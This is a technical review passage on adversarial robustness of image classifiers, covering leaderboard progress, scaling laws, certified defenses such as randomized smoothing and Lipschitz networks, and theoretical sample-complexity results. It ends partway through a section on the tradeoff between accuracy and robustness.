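An April 2026 copy of the leaderboard lists 98 defended networks for the standard test, CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The top network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the main steps toward it and omits a few smaller ones, such as 66.56% in March 2021. Nearly all the leading networks are WideResNets, a standard image-classifier design. In a name like WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic network.

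| Date | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Network | Pictures added to the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| 2019 | 53.08% | 84.92% | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | real photographs |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | real photographs |
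| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| April 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

Percentages make it hard to compare progress at different levels. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. A common remedy is to convert each score $p$ to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

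$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The 2017 network got 44.04% of pictures right and 55.96% wrong, a ratio of 0.79, so its log-odds were $\ln 0.79$, or −0.24. The record's log-odds were 0.66 in October 2020 and 1.03 in April 2024. They rose by 0.90 in the first three and a third years, or about 0.27 a year, and by 0.37 in the next three and a half, or about 0.11 a year. By this measure, progress slowed to about two fifths of its earlier pace.

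The size of the slowdown depends on where the series is split, because a big jump came in October 2020 itself. Splitting at the end of 2019 gives rates of 0.25 a year before and 0.15 after. Progress slowed either way but did not stop. Carlini said in 2024 that the record had barely moved, which understates a gain of almost eight points.

### Claims of a later record

One later result beats the leader under the same kind of test. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% (74.94% in the full results table) for a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The result is not in the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. Even if it is right, it barely changes the trend. The log-odds of 74.97% are 1.10, which keeps the rate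 since October 2020 at about 0.10 a year.

Papers from 2026 claim less than that or use different rules. The largest version of Stalder and colleagues' noise-and-filter defense beats 73.71% by 0.6 points, but they place it only third overall. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% for a network of coupled oscillators, units that rotate and pull their neighbors into step. They used no adversarial training, so the result would be important if confirmed. But their network starts from random states, so they used the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, and they say the score is not directly comparable with those on RobustBench. A diffusion-based purification defense scores 71.29% on the same kind of test, and defenses of that type collapsed when Kassis and colleagues corrected the attack.

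### Whether researchers simply left

Many robustness researchers, including Carlini, moved to language models in these years, so progress on the record may have slowed because fewer people were working on it. The leaderboard gives this idea some support, since 40 of its entries were published in 2021 and 2022, 14 in 2023 and 2024, and none later. The count is a rough guide to effort, because developers have to submit their networks and some, apparently including Wu and colleagues, are not listed.

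This explanation fits the timing badly before 2023. The record's slowest growth before 2024 came in the busiest years, 2021 and 2022, when 40 entries raised it only from 65.87% to 66.56%. Growth sped up when better image generators arrived from another field, and the 14 entries from the next two years raised the record by another seven points. After 2024 the explanation is much more plausible, and the absence of new entries since then is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

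### What bought the gains

About half of the improvement came from more training images. The best leaderboard network trained only on CIFAR-10's own images has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, which is 14 points above the 2017 network. Larger networks and better training methods produced that gain. The remaining 16 points, up to 73.71%, came with added images, though the networks also grew.

The October 2020 paper allows a cleaner comparison because it includes two networks of the same design, WideResNet-70-16. The one trained with extra real photographs reached 65.87%, and the one without reached 57.14%. Developers later replaced the photographs with synthetic pictures from image generators. Networks of this design reached 64.20% with one million synthetic pictures and 66.10% with 100 million. In 2023, one reached 70.69% with only 50 million pictures from a better generator.

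Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of synthetic pictures by changing only their share of the training mix. Their transformer's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with no synthetic pictures to 73.77% with nine for every real one. The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the 17-point gain required no new photographs.

Synthetic images probably help because adversarial training overfits. Huang and colleagues describe how robustness on new images starts to fall during training even while the training loss keeps improving. The network is learning to resist attacks on particular images, and a very large supply of new images makes this overfitting harder.

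Larger networks helped less. Trained on the same 100 million synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters reached 63.38% robust accuracy. A WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, about seven times as many, reached 66.10%, a gain of 2.7 points.

All of these improvements kept the basic method of Mądry and colleagues. They correctly expected larger networks to help, but the improvements also required thousands of times as many training images.

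### Scaling laws and the cost of going further

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far the same recipe could go. They trained hundreds of WideResNets with different numbers of parameters and different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss under attack. Formulas of this kind, called scaling laws, are common in research on language models. For perfect synthetic pictures, theirs is

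$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Less realistic pictures increase both $B$ and $E$, which makes each added picture less useful and lowers the best performance that scaling can reach.

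The formula showed that the 2023 leader was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of compute, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more compute, over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, to train the 73.71% network.

They forecast that with further scaling, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect data. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, close to a billion times what the record network used. This computation would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024.

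These numbers extrapolate across nine powers of ten, so they could easily be off by a large factor. They also apply only to WideResNets trained with this method on this dataset. Wu and colleagues have already passed 73.71% with a large transformer, using a sixth as many distinct synthetic images and a weaker image generator. But their gain also took a lot of training, as the transformer scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs (by the usual count for this dataset) and needed 10,000 to reach 74.97%.

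A ceiling at 90% does not explain why progress slowed after 2020. Replacing $1-p$ with $0.9-p$ in the log-odds calculation allows for such a ceiling by counting 90% as perfect. The yearly gain then still falls by more than half, from 0.31 before October 2020 to 0.14 after it. The record in 2020 was 24 points below the supposed ceiling, and the main obstacle since then has been that each further point takes more resources than the last.

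### Attacked pictures that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues also looked for the cause of the ceiling by checking whether changes of up to 8/255 can alter what a picture shows. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions of these pictures, and the three people then labeled the originals.

People got about 64% of the attacked pictures right on average, 25% lower than for the originals. Assuming that people and GPT-4 would also have been right about the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, accuracy on the whole attacked test would be 90.46% for people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

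The team called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four people labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures, about 7% of the test set, no longer fit their labels. Some of the 727 had become unrecognizable. In 39% of the 727, the attack had produced something like a picture of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

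The three raters came from the team that built the network, so they are a small and not very independent sample. Some of the pictures were also hard to classify before the attack. The estimate of about 90% for people could therefore be several points off, and its close match with the scaling forecast may be partly luck. The basic finding is more secure, because anyone can look at the pictures and see that some plainly show the wrong animal.

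Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network is still about 17 points behind. These pictures make a perfect score impossible, but they account for only about 28% of the network's errors under attack.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* compares the accuracy of 186 robust networks on such pictures with that of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network is right 99.5% of the time. The 98 robust networks are on average 12 points worse, and the ten most robust are about 6 points worse. The leading robust network is right 93.68% of the time, so it makes 6.3 errors per hundred pictures instead of 0.5, roughly thirteen times as many.

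Part of that gap exists because robustness researchers use older designs. The average gap falls from 12 points to 7.6 when robust networks are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For example, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% with ordinary training and 92.44% with one of the best adversarial training recipes.

On CIFAR-10, robust networks have been closing the gap with the best ordinary networks in accuracy on unaltered pictures. Between 2017 and 2024 their accuracy on these pictures rose from 87.14% to 93.68%, even as their robust accuracy rose by 30 points. The gap is still large on harder datasets, averaging 18 points on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and 29 points on CIFAR-100.

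### Attacks outside the threat model

Robustness to one kind of change carries over only partly to another. A second common threat model limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Within this limit, an attacker could change a single color value by half its range, which is far more than the 8/255 limit allows. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, which exceeds the 0.5 limit.

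Huang and colleagues tested networks trained for the 8/255 limit under the Euclidean limit. The 2023 network that scored 70.69% on the standard test scored 69.78% on this one. Wu and colleagues report 84.86% for a network of the same design, trained with the same number of synthetic images but for the Euclidean limit, so training for the wrong attack lowers robust accuracy by about 15 points.

Most of the progress on the standard test carried over to the Euclidean limit. In the same comparison, an older recipe without synthetic images scored 55.27% on the standard test and 62.28% under the Euclidean limit, while a recent transformer scored 71.31% and 72.00%. Small gains in the record carry over less reliably. The network that raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07% scored 68.71% under the Euclidean limit, a point below the previous record holder.

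Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on related collections of photographs and on pictures with ordinary damage such as blur. However, several robust training methods made networks worse at recognizing when a picture belonged to none of their classes.

### Whether robust networks see what people see

A network that resists small changes to images because it has learned what objects look like should also agree with people on unfamiliar pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four highly robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labelling a picture a lion, for instance, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the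 two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices only at chance, between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority vote of the other people predicted a person's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous.

The chance-level result is less striking than it sounds, because when two classifiers always disagree, exactly one of them must match a person's choice, so the four scores have to average about 50%. The experiment could still have found a single classifier that stood out. Reznik and colleagues simulated one that drew the lines between categories where people do, and it matched people about 86% of the time, but none of the four real classifiers came close to that rate.

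Their results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are better evidence of a general gap. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, although 17 classifiers are too few to rule out a moderate link.

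The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to human judgment. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that it does. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified simpler pictures differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. The new pictures also lie far outside the small neighborhoods that adversarial training covers around its training images, so the training did not specify how the networks should classify them.

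### Whether the threat model was worth studying

The most basic criticism of the record is that it measures progress on the wrong problem. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that defense papers had mostly studied "toy games" unconnected to a specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had helped start this line of work, was a co-author.

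In the standard game, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers with that restriction and found few good examples. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but can crop the video or film it off a television screen, and viewers don't mind because they want to see the fight. Someone attacking a voice assistant may need a recording that doesn't sound suspicious, but nobody will compare it with an original. Many attackers can choose which input to start from, and some face no restrictions.

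They also criticized papers for leaving the order of moves unclear. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can easily collect examples and train a detector on them, but the same detector fails if the defender moves first and the attacker can adapt. They suggested that clearer rules might have prevented the cycle in which Carlini and Wagner broke one detector after another.

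This argument has held up well as a criticism of security claims. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score on RobustBench does not make a system safe to deploy. Bartoldson and colleagues have since found that the limit on pixel changes does not even guarantee that a picture keeps its meaning.

The criticism matters less when the record is used to measure how fast a field can solve a precisely stated problem. Gilmer and colleagues were criticizing papers that claimed to improve security, and they accepted that there are other reasons to study small changes. Many of the realistic attackers they describe also have more freedom than the standard one, so defending against them would probably have been harder. Others, such as attackers who cannot see inside the model and can try only a limited number of inputs, would have been easier to stop. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 therefore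 cannot show how fast the field would have moved on a more realistic problem.

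## Formal guarantees: what certified defenses have achieved

A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every change within the threat model, so no future attack can lower its certified accuracy the way AutoAttack lowered many published robustness figures. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes work on formal guarantees as an attempt to escape the "cat-and-mouse game" of defense and attack. So far, certified defenses have covered only small perturbations, had low accuracy on unaltered images, or both.

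### Bounding the outputs layer by layer

The cheapest certificate is interval bound propagation, the method of passing ranges through a network instead of single numbers. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, and each input lies between a lower value $l$ and an upper value $u$. The outputs then lie between

$$\underline{z} = W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline{z} = W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b$$

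Here $W^{+}$ keeps the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The lowest output combines the lowest inputs where the weight is positive with the highest inputs where it is negative. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the method applies it to both ends of the range. At the last layer, the method computes the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each rival. If every lead is above zero, the method certifies the picture.

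The ranges are too wide because the method treats quantities that depend on each other as independent. Suppose a layer copies an input between −1 and 1 into two units, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the method can only establish that it lies between −2 and 2.

A complete verifier removes this excess by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and it is linear in each case, which makes the bounds tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has certified every case or found an adversarial example. Each split can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Brau and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, which means it is NP-hard, although a proposed adversarial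 example is quick to check.

The difficulty appears in practice with networks not trained for verification. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a modern verifier given up to 600 seconds per image. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, the network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

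Researchers therefore use certified training, which originally minimized the loss computed from the interval bounds alone. Tighter bounds would seem an obvious improvement, but training with them worked worse, apparently because they make the loss less smooth and harder to minimize. Recent methods instead combine certified with adversarial training, for example with the loss

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{bound}}$$

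The first term is the loss under a PGD attack, and the second is the loss computed from the interval bounds. A small $\alpha$ gives a more accurate network, but if it is too small, the verifier can certify little. Melis and colleagues replaced the attack term with one that trains the network to match an adversarially trained network's predictions on adversarial images. This gave the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10.

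### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, uses the network to classify each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. It doesn't require analyzing the network. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single picture.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that the network gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change if the attacker's change has a Euclidean length below

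$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or 0.64.

The proof works because moving the picture a little moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Among all networks that give the winning class 90% of the vote, the one most vulnerable to a particular change $\delta$ divides the pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to that change. Its vote for the winning class falls to

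$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a change of length 0.3, this is still about 75%. It falls to 50% at a length of 0.64, where the answer can flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities alone.

This radius falls well short of the standard test, which allows changes of up to 8/255 per value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by an amount $e$ gives a Euclidean length of $e\sqrt{3072}$, so a radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 3/255, per value. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, and with the same noise the correct class would have to win about 99.975% of the votes. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of only up to about 0.4/255 per value.

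More noise increases the radius but also obscures the picture. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% with noise of 0.25 to 44% with noise of 1. There are other ways to derive a per-pixel radius, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes the radii as inherently small under this threat model.

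A program also cannot compute the probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from thousands of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound for $p_A$. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even that too high for security-critical uses. The risk is minor compared with the share of pictures that these classifiers fail to certify at all, but having to run the network tens of thousands of times per picture is a real obstacle.

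Smoothing works only if the network classifies noisy pictures well, which ordinary networks do not. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an existing diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy, then passing the result to an existing classifier. A single denoising step gave better accuracy than the usual sequence of many steps, probably because each extra step adds new noise and destroys information about the original picture.

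The proof for randomized smoothing assumes nothing about the network being smoothed, so it still holds when that network is a diffusion model followed by a classifier. The diffusion-based purification defenses that corrected attacks later broke also combine a diffusion model with a classifier, but they had no proof of robustness.

### Dividing the margin by the sensitivity

A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast its scores can change:

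$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

Here $F(x)$ is the list of class scores for picture $x$. If the constant is known, the lead of the top score over the runner-up gives a safe radius:

$$r(x) = \frac{F_{\text{first}}(x) - F_{\text{second}}(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the top score falling while the second-highest score rises. If $L$ is 1 and the top two scores are 2.5 and 2.2, the radius is $0.3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.21. Computing the radius takes only one run of the network.

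A large lead guarantees nothing without a known constant. Brau and colleagues plot the lead around one CIFAR-10 picture for two networks. The ordinary network has a lead of 10.2 at the picture itself, but the lead falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07. The network with a controlled constant guarantees its answer up to a distance of about 0.24.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on $L$. Szegedy and colleagues made this calculation in 2013 and got very large numbers, which offered an early explanation of why tiny input changes could have such large effects. A bound that large makes the certified radius too small to be useful, so later researchers built networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. Their main tool is the orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it.

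In 2017, Parseval Networks added a penalty to the training loss that pushed the weight matrices toward being orthogonal, but never made them exactly so. Most later designs compute the weights from unconstrained numbers through a formula that always gives a valid matrix, which adds computation to every training step. LipNeXt updates the weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices. It also replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighboring parts of a picture, with shifts by one position. These savings let Hu and colleagues train networks with up to two billion parameters, when most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer.

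Training must also produce large leads, or the certified radii will be correct but close to zero. Researchers use losses that penalize the network until the lead exceeds $\sqrt{2}L$ times the target radius.

Randomized smoothing rests on the same idea. Brau and colleagues show that when $\Phi^{-1}$ is applied to the smoothed probabilities, the difference between two classes can change by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance. In the earlier example, dividing the lead on this scale, 2.56, by the sensitivity, 4, again gives 0.64.

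Certifying robustness to attacks that can change every pixel by a limited amount requires a different network design. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proved that standard Lipschitz networks cannot represent some functions needed for this kind of robustness. It also introduced SortNet, a network whose units sort their inputs by size. SortNet set a record for certified robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

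### Certified accuracy over time

Certified figures are only comparable under the same threat model. The table keeps the main ones apart.

| Test | Year | Method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 2020 | layer-by-layer bounds | 32.24% | 44.73% |
| | 2022 | SortNet | 40.39% | 54.84% |
| | 2023 | SortNet with generated pictures | 41.78% | 54.75% |
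| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 | 2021 | Lipschitz network | 61.4% | 74.6% |
| | 2025 | Lipschitz network (BRONet) | 70.6% | 81.6% |
| | 2026 | LipNeXt | 73.2% | 85.0% |
| | 2026 | LipNeXt with generated pictures | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 0.5 | 2019 | smoothing | 49% | 67% |
| | 2022 | smoothing with a diffusion model | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 1 | 2019 | smoothing | 37% | 57% |
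| | 2022 | smoothing with a diffusion model | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| | 2026 | LipNeXt | 22.4% | 41.0% |

On the standard test, the 2020 figure comes from a network presented at that year's ICLR conference, and RobustBench also lists its accuracy under attack, 32.64%. Nearly all the progress since then had happened by 2022. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues added 1.4 points by training SortNet on generated pictures (*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, 2023). In their longest training runs, going from one million generated pictures to ten million only raised the result from 41.76% to 41.78%. Melis and colleagues' June 2026 comparison contains no higher result.

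Networks trained with interval bounds have made even less progress at 8/255. The plain method certifies 35.28% when carefully tuned, and Melis and colleagues reached 35.84% after years of refinements by many groups. At 2/255, the same refinements raised certified accuracy from 55.99% to 65.08%. De Palma found that a similar use of adversarially trained teachers brought no clear gain in certified accuracy at 8/255, and suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited there. SortNet's better result is consistent with that but does not prove it.

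Progress under the small Euclidean limit has been much faster. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 20 percentage points between 2021 and January 2026. In log-odds, this is about 0.2 a year, roughly twice the rate of the empirical record on the standard test since October 2020. About half of the gain came from training on generated images, much as it did for adversarial training.

However, 36/255 is a very small limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change. An attacker could move one color value by 36 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or all 3,072 values by only about 0.65 of a step each, whereas the standard test allows eight steps for every value. At a Euclidean limit of 108/255, the largest LipNeXt network trained with generated pictures certifies only 55.8%.

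On ImageNet, smoothing still gives the best results at larger radii. At a radius of 1, the 2022 diffusion method certifies more than twice as many pictures as LipNeXt does. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) introduces a method 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion pipelines, but reports that those pipelines still do better on this dataset. At a radius of 3, however, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of pictures with the diffusion method, while an earlier smoothing method had certified 23.4%.

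LipNeXt's results are interesting mainly because they improve with scale, whereas earlier Lipschitz networks stopped improving as they grew. The best of those earlier networks certified 14.2% at a radius of 1, while LipNeXt certifies 21.1% with one billion parameters and 22.4% with two billion. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it. Scaling therefore helps, but doubling the parameters for 1.3 points is an inefficient way to close a 32-point gap to smoothing.

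### Whether the gap to empirical defenses is closing

At 8/255, the gap between the best certified accuracy and the best leaderboard accuracy under attack has grown from 27 points in early 2020 to 32 now. The two figures were 32.24% and 59.53% then, and are 41.78% and 73.71% today. The best certified accuracy is still below the 44.04% that the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues achieves under AutoAttack. The best certified network also misclassifies almost half of all unaltered pictures, while the leading adversarially trained network classifies 93.68% of them correctly.

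Part of this gap arises because work on interval bounds used small networks. Melis and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they trained the same seven-layer design with both adversarial and certified methods. At 2/255, the adversarially trained version kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the certified version had a guarantee for 65.08%. At 8/255, the figures were 41.99% and 35.84%. The certified version trailed by more in ordinary accuracy, about 9 points at 2/255 and 20 at 8/255.

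Better verifiers would not help the certified network much, because its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was only 36.69%, and no verifier could certify a higher accuracy than that. The remaining problem is to train a network that is accurate and robust, and whose robustness can be proved.

On CIFAR-10, the 2022 diffusion method has a certified accuracy of 65.5% for Euclidean changes of up to 0.5. Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% with adversarial training in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), about 19 points higher. The gap may now be smaller, because *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods at this limit.

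Certified defenses do best at a perturbation limit of 36/255. LipNeXt's accuracy on unperturbed inputs is 92.7%, within a percentage point of that of the leading adversarially trained network for the standard test. Its certified accuracy at this limit is 81.7%, so no empirical defense could beat it by more than 18.3 points.

### What a certificate does not guarantee

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently calls a cat a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will also call every picture within a certain radius a dog. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but measuring it requires labeled test pictures. A new picture has no such label, so the user knows the radius but still has to trust the classifier's answer.

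The guarantee also covers only the stated changes. BRONet, the 2025 network in the table, comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). It has certificates for 70.6% of test pictures at a Euclidean limit of 36/255. Under attacks that could change each value by 2/255, it kept 68.8% accuracy, more than its certificates guaranteed. At 8/255 it kept only 21.0%. A change of 8/255 to every value is twelve times as long as the certified limit, so this drop does not contradict the proof, but it does show that a guarantee for one set of changes may be a poor guide to accuracy under a larger set. Neither set includes rotating or cropping a picture.

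A guarantee proved for real numbers can also fail because the code that computes it rounds them. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known certified defense. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for more digits than the code had left uncertified. A common method of estimating how much a layer stretches its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the guaranteed radius too large. Methods that approach from above avoid this error. Tobler and colleagues have also written a certifier whose code comes with a machine-checked proof.

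Finally, Lipschitz-based methods do not work for every kind of network. Attention, the central mechanism in transformers, has no Lipschitz constant in its standard form, because there is no limit to how sharply its output can change as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing can use a transformer, as Carlini and colleagues did, because it relies only on the network's outputs.

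### Why certified gains deserve more trust

The strongest reason to value certified results is that, if the proof and the code are correct, a higher record reflects a real gain in guaranteed robustness. Empirical results offered no such assurance before AutoAttack, and even now an empirical figure is reliable only if nobody has missed a better attack.

Certified results are also easier to check than empirical ones, each of which may need its own adaptive attack. Checking a certified defense means checking one general proof and one program, both of which can be reused for later networks. The GloRo errors show that this check is necessary, but correcting a certifier is much less work than anticipating every attack.

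This argument gives more reason to trust the measurements than to think they have practical value. Researchers made their fastest gains at a limit about one twelfth as large as the standard one, and reliable results on that much easier problem are not evidence that the harder one is close to being solved. Certified accuracy can also stall because a proof method is too weak for the networks people want to use, as happens with adversarially trained networks. Still, the certified record is a good place to start for anyone who wants to know whether the field was advancing. It shows real and fairly steady progress against very small changes, but a rise of only 1.4 points since 2022 on the test that most of the field has used.

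## Theoretical results: what explains the difficulty

We can't tell from the leaderboard or the certified record whether researchers were approaching a limit on robustness or only working on a hard problem. A proof that no classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust could settle this. The hardness of verification does not, because an accurate and robust network could exist even if its robustness were hard to check. Since 2018, several papers have proved impossibility results of roughly this kind for artificial data, but nobody has proved one for photographs under the 8/255 perturbation limit.

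### How much data robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of training examples needed for ordinary and for robust accuracy. In its main model, an input is a list of $d$ numbers, generated by adding noise to the mean of its class. The entries of one class's mean are about 1 in size, and the other class's mean is the negative of the first. The noise in each number can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so no single number reveals much about the class.

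One labeled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error. But if an attacker can change each of an input's $d$ coordinates by up to $\varepsilon$, every learning algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a factor of $\log d$.

The gap arises because noise largely cancels in ordinary use but not under attack. A simple classifier takes its one training example as a list of weights and computes the weighted sum of the numbers in a new input. The weights are mostly noise, but over thousands of numbers the noise largely cancels and the signal adds up to about $d$. An attacker can shift each number by up to $\varepsilon$ in the direction opposed to the correct answer, as determined by the sign of its weight. The damage is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, noise included. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise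 in the weights by $\sqrt{n}$. Apart from constants, this reduces the damage to $\varepsilon d^{5/4}/\sqrt{n}$, which falls below the signal once $n$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

This result allows robustness with enough data, and it depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every number in the data is +1 or −1. Classifiers that only weight and add the numbers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each number to +1 or −1 first removes the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, had been much easier to protect than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified all of the attacked training pictures but only 47% of the attacked test pictures.

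The extra examples don't all need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) both proved this in the same model. A classifier built from a few labeled examples predicts the labels of the rest, and a second classifier trained with those predicted labels is robust.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

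*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a difficulty that no amount of data can remove. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of the input equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other features, say 10,000 of them, are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.06.

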